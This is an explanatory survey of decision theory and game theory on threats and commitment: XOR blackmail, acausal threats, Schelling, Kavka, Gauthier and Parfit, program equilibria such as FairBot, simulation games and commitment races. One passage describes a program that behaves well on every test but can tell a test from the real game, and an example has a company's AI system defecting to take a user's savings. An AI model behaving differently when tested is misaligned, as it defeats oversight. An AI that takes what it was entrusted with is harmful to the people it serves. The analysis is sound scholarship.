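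### XOR Blackmail

A predictor can also take money from an EDT agent without threatening him. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how he would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter if exactly one of the following is true:

- There are no termites, and he would pay.
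- There are termites, and he would refuse.

In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of these". She explains the rule in the letter, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that her predictions are never wrong.

An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if he pays, there are no termites and he loses only $1,000. If he refuses, there are termites and he loses $1,000,000. Paying would be much better news, so he pays. But the predictor never touches the house, and his choice has no effect on whether it has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, the two policies compare as follows:

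| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do, but payers also lose $1,000 whenever their house has no termites, which makes them $990 poorer on average. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, an investor faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. An investor who would refuse loses $600,000 on average, and one who would pay loses $100.2 million.

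CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent treats the letter and the termites as fixed, so he sees paying as a waste of $1,000. An FDT agent thinks that a different decision would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether there were termites. If he has termites, he reasons that had he been willing to pay, he would still have had termites but no letter.

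Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the EDT agent pays even if he knows himself perfectly, so the self-knowledge that some defenders of EDT rely on in the smoking lesion problem does not help here. His mistake is to take the letter's arrival as given before he chooses. If he could choose a policy before any letter arrived, he would do the calculation in the table and decide to refuse.

### Threats without any contact

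In a purely acausal threat, the target receives no letter and cannot stop the harm by giving in. Suppose again that giving in would reduce the target's utility by 1 unit and the harm would reduce it by 5. The threatener predicts his choice with 90% accuracy and harms those she expects to refuse. The target thinks there is a 50% chance that someone like her exists and has adopted this policy.

A CDT agent refuses because his choice cannot change the probability of harm, so he would only lose 1 unit by giving in. He paid in Mechanical Blackmail because paying would stop the program, but here nothing he does will stop the threatener. If she understands how he reasons, she has no reason to threaten him. But the same reasoning prevents him from engaging in acausal trade.

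A CDT agent is not always immune to these threats. If the threatener will later live in the agent's world and can find out what he did, his choice does affect her. He may also suspect that he is the simulation she is using to make her prediction. In that case his choice would cause the prediction, and he may give in if he cares about the person being simulated.

An EDT agent gives in if refusing would be bad enough news. If his choice is no evidence about whether the threatener has adopted her policy, refusing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Giving in has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.25, so he gives in. But refusing could also be good news, because she gains nothing by threatening people who refuse. If refusing would lower his probability that she has adopted the policy from 50% to 10%, its expected loss would be only 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45, and he would refuse.

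FDT and UDT agents do similar calculations, but they count only connections that run through their own reasoning. If the threatener adopts her policy only after working out that people like the target would give in, a decision to refuse means she never adopts it. If she instead fixed her policy without considering how he would respond, perhaps to make it credible, his reasoning affects only her prediction of whether he will give in. He then loses 2.25 by refusing and 1.25 by giving in, so an FDT agent gives in. The table shows the verdicts with these numbers.

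| | Her policy depends on his reasoning | Her policy is fixed, but she models his reasoning | Her policy is fixed, and she predicts him from a statistical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| EDT | Refuses | Gives in | May give in |
| FDT and UDT | Refuse | Give in | Probably refuse |

The last column is the least certain. MacAskill points out that a predictor can do quite well without modelling anyone's reasoning. If Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box, the predictor could just ask people where they came from. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defines the relevant connection as one between implementations of the same mathematical function, and a table of national averages does not implement anyone's decision procedure. FDT therefore seems to recommend two-boxing against this predictor and ignoring a threatener who used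 the same method.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also points out that the averages come from people with their own decision procedures, so an agent who imagines his procedure giving a different answer might imagine their answers changing too. Demski thinks the connection could be real but weak. Perhaps 10% of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they read as children. A Scot who two-boxes for the same reason could imagine that group choosing differently, but this might not be enough to change the prediction.

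MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever a familiar one shows none, and none where the familiar one shows a minus. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculators are doing different sums, but if it means "positive", they are doing the same sums in different notation. Nothing in the machines determines which description is correct. Demski replies that these connections between systems could be partly subjective, as probabilities are for many theorists, though he concedes that more subjectivity is a drawback. Two targets with the same evidence about a distant threatener could then reasonably disagree about whether giving in is the right choice under FDT.

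Following FDT can also leave an agent worse off when nobody is making a threat. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, whereas a CDT agent stays childless and is happier. James replied that the father could not have faced the same choice, because nothing in the story gives him a reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced it.

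Demski says that UDT's standard of judging policies by the agent's original beliefs is clear for single-player problems, but does not yet cover games with several players or uncertainty about the results of one's own reasoning. An acausal threat involves both. Each party's best policy depends on whether the other will respond to it.

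## Refusing threats and carrying them out

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer predicts what her target will do before making her own decision, so she adapts to him. In an acausal threat, the target is also trying to predict the threatener, and either of them could be the one who adapts.

Suppose the threatener's policy is either to make no threats or to threaten the target and harm him if he refuses. The target can either give in to threats or refuse them. If he gives in, he loses 10 units and she gains 10. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he loses 100 and she loses 1. The table lists his payoff first.

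| | She makes no threats | She threatens and carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| He gives in | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| He refuses | 0, 0 | −100, −1 |

An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither party would gain by switching alone. This game has two, leaving aside policies that involve chance. In the first, he refuses and she makes no threats. She would lose 1 by starting to threaten him, and he would gain nothing by becoming willing to give in. In the second, she always threatens and he gives in. He would lose another 90 by refusing, and she would lose her 10 by stopping.

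If the threatener thinks her target will give in with probability p, her expected gain from making the threat is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11. If he thinks she will carry out the threat with probability q, he loses 100q on average by refusing and 10 by giving in, so he should give in when q is above 1/10. To deter her, he therefore has to convince her that he would refuse with probability above 10/11, whereas she only has to convince him that she would follow through with probability above 1/10. If both are completely unsure of each other and set p and q at 1/2, she makes the threat and he gives in.

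### Why a threat needs a commitment

This assumes that the threatener would carry out her threat. Suppose instead that she can reconsider after he refuses. Harming him would then only lower her payoff by 1, so she does not do it. If he can foresee this, he refuses, and if she can foresee his refusal, she has no reason to threaten him.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) noticed that this kind of threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat before or after the target acts. She does have an incentive to commit herself to carrying it out, because the threat can make the target give in, and if it does, she never has to carry it out. Suppose she arranges to forfeit 5 to a third party if she backs down. She would now lose less by carrying out the threat than by backing down, so q rises to 1, the target gives in, and she keeps her 5.

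Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could get around this by finding the third party and paying him to cancel the bet. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work in foreign-aid negotiations under the Marshall Plan.

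Without a way to commit to threats, a theory of deterrence has to treat people inconsistently. In *Double Deterrence*, Frank Zagare (2023) complains that classical deterrence theory assumes players are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. Commitment removes the inconsistency, because a threatener who can no longer relent does not have to be irrational to carry out the threat.

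Threateners can also stake their reputation, or delegate the threat to someone whose pay depends on carrying it out. They can pretend to be vengeful, though Schelling thought this worked best for people who really are. Almost all of these methods need an audience, a court or some other contact with the target, so a threatener who will never meet the target can rely on little except being the kind of agent who carries out threats.

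A threat of greater harm can work even if the target thinks it is less likely to be carried out. If the threatener could inflict a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the target should give in even if he thought there was only slightly more than a 1% chance that she would do it. Schelling argued that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. But the threat may fail. If she would then lose 100 by inflicting the larger harm, she would need to be more than 10/11 sure that he would give in for the threat to be worth making.

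### Staying out of reach

Schelling thought the target's best defence was to do the forbidden thing before anyone could threaten him over it. A driver has nothing to gain from threatening a police officer who wrote the licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to him. The target can also share the risk with others, for example through insurance, appear too stubborn or confused to respond, or make himself unreachable. A kidnapper who cannot reach the victim's family cannot collect a ransom, and Schelling suggested, not very seriously, a law that would immediately confine all the victim's friends and relatives.

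These defences work only if they are in place before the threatener commits herself. Being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help the target if she has already bound herself to act. Real ignorance may be more convincing than pretended ignorance, but if the threatener doesn't notice it and commits herself anyway, both sides lose.

The target of an acausal threat can choose not to work out what distant threateners want. Like avoiding the messenger who carries an ordinary threat, this doesn't help against a threatener who settled on her policy without considering whether he would understand it.

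### Kavka's paradoxes

Could someone make a credible commitment just by intending to retaliate? In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to strike back. A bluff would probably fail because leaks or spies would expose it. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

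Kavka argued that it would be right for the nation to form this intention and wrong to act on it. That conflicts with the principle, which he traced through Aquinas, Kant and many others, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He thought the principle seemed obvious because intentions usually matter only through the acts they produce. But a deterrent intention also has what he called "autonomous effects", because it changes what other people do. If it succeeds, the nation never has to act on it.

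Kavka then argued that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate at all. Such an agent knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. An agent that does not accept those reasons as conclusive is not moral, and one that accepts them but is still disposed to retaliate is not rational. The agent could promise itself to strike back, but he thought this would only be trying to form the intention.

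Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) isolates the difficulty by leaving out the enemy and the moral stakes. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the person may then change their mind and keep it. By the afternoon, drinking can only make them ill. Kavka concluded that a rational person would not drink, would know this at midnight, and so could not form the intention that earns the money. Similarly, the threatener wants to intend to carry out her threat because of the intention's effect on the target, and she has no separate reason to carry it out.

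### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier argued that it is rational to drink the toxin, and wrote that he thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". His retelling moves the drinking to eight in the morning and has a donor who judges for himself whether the intention is sincere. Almost anyone would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight, if that would convince the donor. Deciding to drink it is an easier way to get the same million. On Kavka's account, a rational person has to get around her own rationality to become rich.

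He had applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence in 1984, arguing that if it was rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it was also rational to retaliate when deterrence failed. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, likewise held that someone who has justified making a threat does not need a separate justification for carrying it out. David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He saw nothing inconsistent in approving of an intention and later condemning the act, since the intention and the act are judged separately.

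Lewis offered one argument on Gauthier's side. Forming an intention may involve giving oneself a desire to carry it out, and acting on that desire would then be rational. But Lewis replied that such an act serves only the implanted desire, not the person's desires as a whole. The same reply applies to Schwarz's target, who refuses because he has come to value defying blackmailers. He is acting on a real desire, but if he acquired it only as protection, it may conflict with everything else he cares about.

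By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn his defence of carrying out failed threats. Under his new test, a commitment passes if a person who keeps it will be better off than if she had never made one. A commitment to drink the toxin passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A failed threat does not pass, because carrying it out in the game above leaves the threatener with −1, and she would have had 0 if she had made no threat. If she knows this in advance, she cannot sincerely make the threat.

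The test also rules out defensive threats. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one of them plans to stop contributing because the other will have to maintain it anyway. The second farmer threatens to let the lane fall apart. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave her worse off than maintaining the lane alone, so she can't sincerely make the threat, even though she only wants to preserve a fair arrangement.

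The test also rules out some promises that are worth making. Suppose a farmer will get 5 if she and her neighbour harvest separately. If they help each other, she has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, an average of 6.4. She would like to promise her help in return for his, but if she is unlucky she will wish she had never promised, and under the test she then need not keep her promise. Her neighbour gets 9 by harvesting alone, 10 if they help each other, and nothing if he helps and she does not. If she will keep her promise only when she is lucky, he would get 8 on average by accepting it, which is less than the 9 he gets alone, so he declines.

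Gauthier's solution was to apply the test to whole policies. Suppose a threatener approaches twenty people under the payoffs in the table. She gains 50 from the five who give in and loses 15 by carrying out her threat against the other fifteen. She is 35 better off than if she had never threatened anyone, so under the revised test she should carry out each threat that fails. Her policy leaves her better off whenever more than one target in eleven gives in, the same threshold as before.

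He excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, where the threatener would lose more from a single failure than she could ever gain from her policy. No rational agent could sincerely make one, because she would know that she would not carry it out. He also suggested that the rational reply to a threatener may be a policy of resistance, and that fully rational people might therefore never threaten one another, but he did not explore that possibility.

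### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) thought that no revision would save Gauthier's approach. He imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone disposed to carry out threats whatever the cost, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. Since both can see this, the threats should stop. Then the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

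Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but would be irrational for him to ignore this threat. Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. He later held that people should act on a disposition only if they still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives go better, and the bomb seems to remove that reason. Parfit responded by changing the story so that the disposition saved the man's life some years ago, leaving him better off overall, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should keep the coconut and die.

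Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is beneficial. That would save the man on the beach. But Parfit points out that it would also allow people to break a promise as soon as they could do so secretly and profitably, and Gauthier wanted to defend keeping promises.

In another of Parfit's cases, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats have become useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was sensible, but Parfit thinks it would be absurd to call burning the manuscripts rational just because a useful state of mind caused it.

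Even if people would do better by believing that carrying out threats is rational, the belief could still be false. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that acting rationally requires being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. The reward would give them a reason to acquire the belief without making it true.

For Parfit and Lewis, it may be rational for the threatener to become someone who carries out threats, and for the target to become someone who ignores them, but acting on either disposition is irrational. On Gauthier's 1984 view, both parties are rational in acquiring these dispositions and in acting on them. Both accounts treat the threatener and the target alike.

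### The same argument on both sides

A target who knows that the threatener is predicting him can reason that if he always refuses, she will see that threatening him is pointless and won't do it, so he gets 0 instead of −10. But the threatener also knows that he is predicting her. If she always carries out her threats, he will see that refusing is pointless and give in, so she gets 10 instead of 0.

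The target and the blackmailer each treat their own policy as settled and expect the other to adapt. They can't both be right, and if both follow this reasoning, the target loses 100 and the blackmailer loses 1. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusal in Mechanical Blackmail because the problem specifies that the blackmailer adapts to the target. If a problem specified that the target adapted to the blackmailer, FDT would recommend a policy of carrying out threats to the blackmailer. When the problem does not specify who adapts, the argument for refusing is no stronger than the argument for threatening.

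The total payoff is zero in both equilibria, because giving in only moves 10 units from one party to the other. If some of the 10 units were lost in the transfer, the total would be higher without threats. An impartial observer might care about that, but a threatener who cares only about her own payoff would still prefer to receive what was left.

The target might instead argue that he is only trying to keep his baseline, meaning what he would have had if the threatener had left him alone. She can agree about the baseline, admit that she is making a threat, and still expect it to work. The baseline helps him only if both of them expect people to defend it, and strangers have little reason to expect that.

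Conflict favours the threatener in this game because she would lose only 1, while the target would lose 100. If carrying out the threat also lost her 100, she would threaten him only if she were more than 10/11 sure that he would give in, so even a modest chance of refusal would protect him.

The test Gauthier used to distinguish promises from threats rejects a single refusal as well as a single failed threat. A target who refuses a real threat loses 100, and he would have lost only 10 if he had never resolved to refuse. As a policy, refusal passes the test if it prevents more than nine in ten of the threats he would otherwise face. The ban on apocalyptic threats also has a counterpart for targets, who could not sincerely resolve to refuse if the loss from one failure would exceed all the losses the policy could ever prevent. With these payoffs, the target reaches that limit long before the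 threatener does.

A better argument for refusal is based on the rule agents would choose before they knew which side of a threat they would be on. If agents make threats and give in to them without mistakes, each agent averages 0, the same as in a world without threats. But if targets refuse one threat in twenty, the two parties lose a combined average of 5.05 per threat, and everyone would do better if all agents refused and none threatened. An updateless (UDT) agent that judges policies from a sufficiently early standpoint might accept this argument, but an agent that has always expected to be the stronger party has no such reason to agree.

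The remaining difference is who can commit. If the threatener can't, she would back down, so the target can safely refuse whether or not he can commit. If only the threatener can, the target gives in. The tie arises only when both can, and Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, reliable way to bind themselves. An agent that sticks to the best policy can commit itself as either threatener or target. As a target, it is protected from threateners who examine it before they commit, but if a threatener's policy is already fixed, it loses 100 by refusing.

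## Agents that can read each other's programs

In the game above, the threatener and the target each did best by fixing a policy and leaving the other to adapt. Game theorists have also studied games in which neither player can hide a policy. Each player writes a program to play for her, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one, given the other's program. It is hard to say how a program should reason about another program that is reasoning about it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this approach avoids the problem, because choosing which program to submit is an ordinary game between two people.

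In their example, two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on the climate at 2 units, whoever gives it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units. The table lists Fund 1's payoff first.

| | Fund 2 gives to the climate | Fund 2 gives to its town |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to the climate | 40,000, 40,000 | 20,000, 50,000 |
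| Fund 1 gives to its town | 50,000, 20,000 | 30,000, 30,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without programs, both funds clean their own streets.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest solution is a program that gives to the climate if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise gives to its own fund's town. If both funds submit this program, each gets 40,000. If only one does, its program gives to its town, and the other fund gets at most 30,000. Several theorists found this program independently in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 in the paper that introduced program equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

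Nobody can exploit CliqueBot, but it is brittle. Both programs defect if one copy has an extra space, or if it uses "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" instead of the equivalent "if they match, cooperate; otherwise defect". The two funds' software would probably differ anyway, because the funds support different causes. People can agree on a text only if they can talk beforehand.

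Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained the words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent's program and copy the result, but two programs that did this to each other would never finish, because each run would start another.

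Barasz and colleagues describe agents that try to prove what an opponent will do instead of running its program. Their FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

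Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
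2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. The formal system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself. It can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages and can even use different formal systems, if these systems have enough in common. A real program has to stop searching eventually, but Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that the result still holds if the limit on proof length is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since verified such results by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

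The outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove. A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Löb's theorem applies to it as it does to FairBot, but with the labels "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so two of these programs defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that the trusting program cooperates against a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, while FairBot defects. Exchanging the labels turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

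FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated whatever it did, which in the funds example wastes 10,000 units. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Its designers compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker, since nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting such programs is wise, because a strategic opponent might sometimes submit an unconditional cooperator and at other times a program that rewards only those who would have cooperated with the unconditional cooperator.

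### Cooperating by simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returned to the idea of running the opponent's program and fixed the endless loop. With a small probability e, Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its action.

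Suppose two such programs meet and e is 1%. Each program that starts running has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately and a 99% chance of starting one more. The chance that the chain continues beyond n programs is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 programs and 0.004% for 1,000. This chance shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/e = 100 programs. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies this, and so on back to the two real players, so both cooperate every time.

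A fund does worse by defecting against this program. If it switches from the climate to its town, it gains 10,000 directly, but its partner then gives to the climate only 1% of the time, so the fund loses 0.99 × 20,000 = 19,800. The fund can't cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game, because its program receives the same input in both. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

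A smaller e makes the program harder to exploit but slower. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs. With three or more players, each run can start several others, so the simulations may multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go.

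### Why causal reasoners can use these programs

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) defects against its twin. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) explains that submitting a program is different because the other program will read it, so the choice of program causes the other side's move. If Fund 2 has submitted CliqueBot, a CDT manager at Fund 1 submits a copy to get 40,000 rather than 30,000. The programs don't need a decision theory, since CliqueBot only compares two texts.

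A commenter called interstice objected that a CDT agent who makes such commitments whenever they help is in effect following an acausal theory. DiGiovanni answered that the agent makes a commitment only when others will see it and respond to it. CDT and acausal theories still disagree when someone has already read the agent's program, as in the case of the AI system whose old source code the researcher held.

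### Which agreements can be stable

Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" that describes every outcome program equilibria can produce. A set of payoffs is possible if and only if the players can achieve it by some choice of strategies and each player gets at least her worst case, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. To support an outcome, each program plays its assigned strategy if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise punishes the other player. A player who submits a different program gets no more than her worst case.

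Each fund can guarantee itself 30,000 by giving to its own town, so any achievable outcome that gives both at least 30,000 can be an equilibrium. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the funds' payoffs, the first would average 32,000 and the second 44,000. The first fund would prefer equal terms, but if it submits a program that requires them, its partner stops giving to the climate.

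The range is even wider when two players divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each player's worst case is 0, so both a 50 to 50 split and a 99 to 1 split can be equilibria. Given her opponent's program, the player who gets 1 unit would get nothing if she submitted any other program. But if one player's program accepts only 99 to 1 and the other's accepts only 50 to 50, both get nothing unless the programs include some way to renegotiate.

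Agents that can read each other's code can therefore reach an agreement, but reading the code doesn't determine its terms. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games, programs like FairBot leave the players with a bargaining problem. DiGiovanni considers bargaining problems more dangerous than prisoner's dilemmas, because players in a prisoner's dilemma can agree on what they would both like to happen, whereas in bargaining each player wants a different agreement and may risk conflict to get it.

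The theorem also covers threats. A threatener who has submitted a program cannot relent, so she no longer needs a side bet or a reputation to make her threat credible. In the earlier threat game, the target can limit his loss to 10 by giving in, and the threatener can guarantee herself 0 by making no threats. Any average transfer from 0 (no extortion) to 10 (extortion every time) can therefore occur in equilibrium.

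Harsher terms are possible if giving in doesn't guarantee the target's safety. Suppose the threatener could make him lose 100 whatever he did, and he could hand over any amount up to 100. Her program could spare him only if his program hands over 99, and submitting a program that does so would still be his best choice, since he would lose 99 instead of 100. The more harm a player can do, the worse the other player's terms can be in equilibrium. All this assumes that both programs respond to what they read, but a player might prefer to submit one that does not.

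### When reading a partner is costly

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In the main example, Alice can let a company's AI system manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, she expects it to defect, so she leaves her money in the bank.

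Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to find out what the system will do. In one equilibrium, the system defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

- Alice expects 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 from trusting blindly, and 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 from simulating.
- The company gets $25,000 if the system cooperates, and 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 on average if it defects.

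Both do better than they would without simulation, although there is still an equilibrium in which Alice walks away. If simulating cost only $1,000, the system would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would simulate as often as before. The paper proves that whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

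In other games the power to simulate can hurt either side. If one player wins by guessing a number the other has picked, simulation helps the guesser at the other's expense. It can also hurt the player who has it, as in this game, where the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

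Without simulation, the partner always does better by playing left, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. If the partner knows that the simulator will simulate him first, he can play right. Her best reply is then to play up, which gives her only 1 and raises his payoff from 1 to 2. She can end up worse off in this way even if simulating is free and optional.

Threats work in a similar way. Kovařík and colleagues consider threat games with one equilibrium that favours the threatener and another that favours the target. If someone pays a player to simulate the other, the equilibrium that favours the simulator disappears. A threatener who simulates her target finds that he will refuse, so she leaves him alone. If the target simulates the threatener instead, he finds that she will carry out her threat, so he gives in. However, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes the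 best reply to what the simulation shows, so their model doesn't cover a threatener who simulates her target but has bound herself to harm him if he refuses.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two partners could each earn 100 from a joint project, with one of them choosing a four-letter password to protect the profits. If his partner could simulate his choice, she would learn the password and steal the money. He would foresee this and turn down the project.

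### When reading reveals only part of the program

Simulating a program may reveal how likely each move is without revealing which one the program will make. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, find that this can remove the benefit of simulation in a simple trust game. Alice gains $20,000 if she trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, and loses $100,000 if it defects. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six, because she won't lose money on average. Bob therefore has no reason to build a robot that cooperates more often than that. But trusting such a robot earns Alice nothing on average, so she can't recover the cost of simulating it. She therefore doesn't simulate, and cooperation collapses.

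Cooperation is still possible if Alice can also trust the robot partially, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates more than about 88% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he keeps the robot's cooperation rate at that level, where trusting the robot is worth about $5,900 to Alice. If simulation is cheap enough, both are better off. Partial information can also protect privacy. If the partner with the savings account picks his password at random, a simulation that reveals only the odds will not reveal the password, and the project can go ahead.

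The advantages of reading programs disappear when players can see too little of them. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can change how their programs behave without changing anything the opponent sees. One example is a program that behaves well on every test but can tell a test from the real game. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Strangers who have never had contact see none of each other's code, so they can escape this result only if their choices are linked in some other way, such as through the shared reasoning that functional decision theory (FDT) relies on.

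## Racing to commit first

In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. A player who expects the other side's program to adapt to hers may do better with a program that ignores the other's, and she may want to choose it before she learns anything that could change her mind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this incentive can push agents to commit much too early.

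Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever giving in is less bad for them than the threatened harm. He also calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control the other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees her do it and still has his own wheel.

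Such agents do care about their reputations. A child who reasons this way will refuse to hand over his lunch money if giving in today means more bullying tomorrow. Kokotajlo thinks this protection fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little. It can fail even if the parties meet repeatedly. Repeated games have a folk theorem much like the one for programs, and it too allows very unequal outcomes.

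### An example with 100 units

Suppose two agents have to split 100 units, and each can demand either 60 or 40. If the demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing. Otherwise each gets what it demanded. The table lists the first agent's payoff first.

| | Second demands 40 | Second demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| First demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a form of Chicken, in which demanding 60 corresponds to driving straight. An agent that demands 40 always gets 40. If an agent thinks the other will demand 40 with probability p, it expects 60p from demanding 60, which is more than 40 when p is above 2/3. An agent that puts p at 90% expects 54 from demanding 60, so two such agents both demand 60 and get nothing. Neither has miscalculated, and their belief may even be reasonable, since nine in ten of the agents they could have met might really demand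 40.

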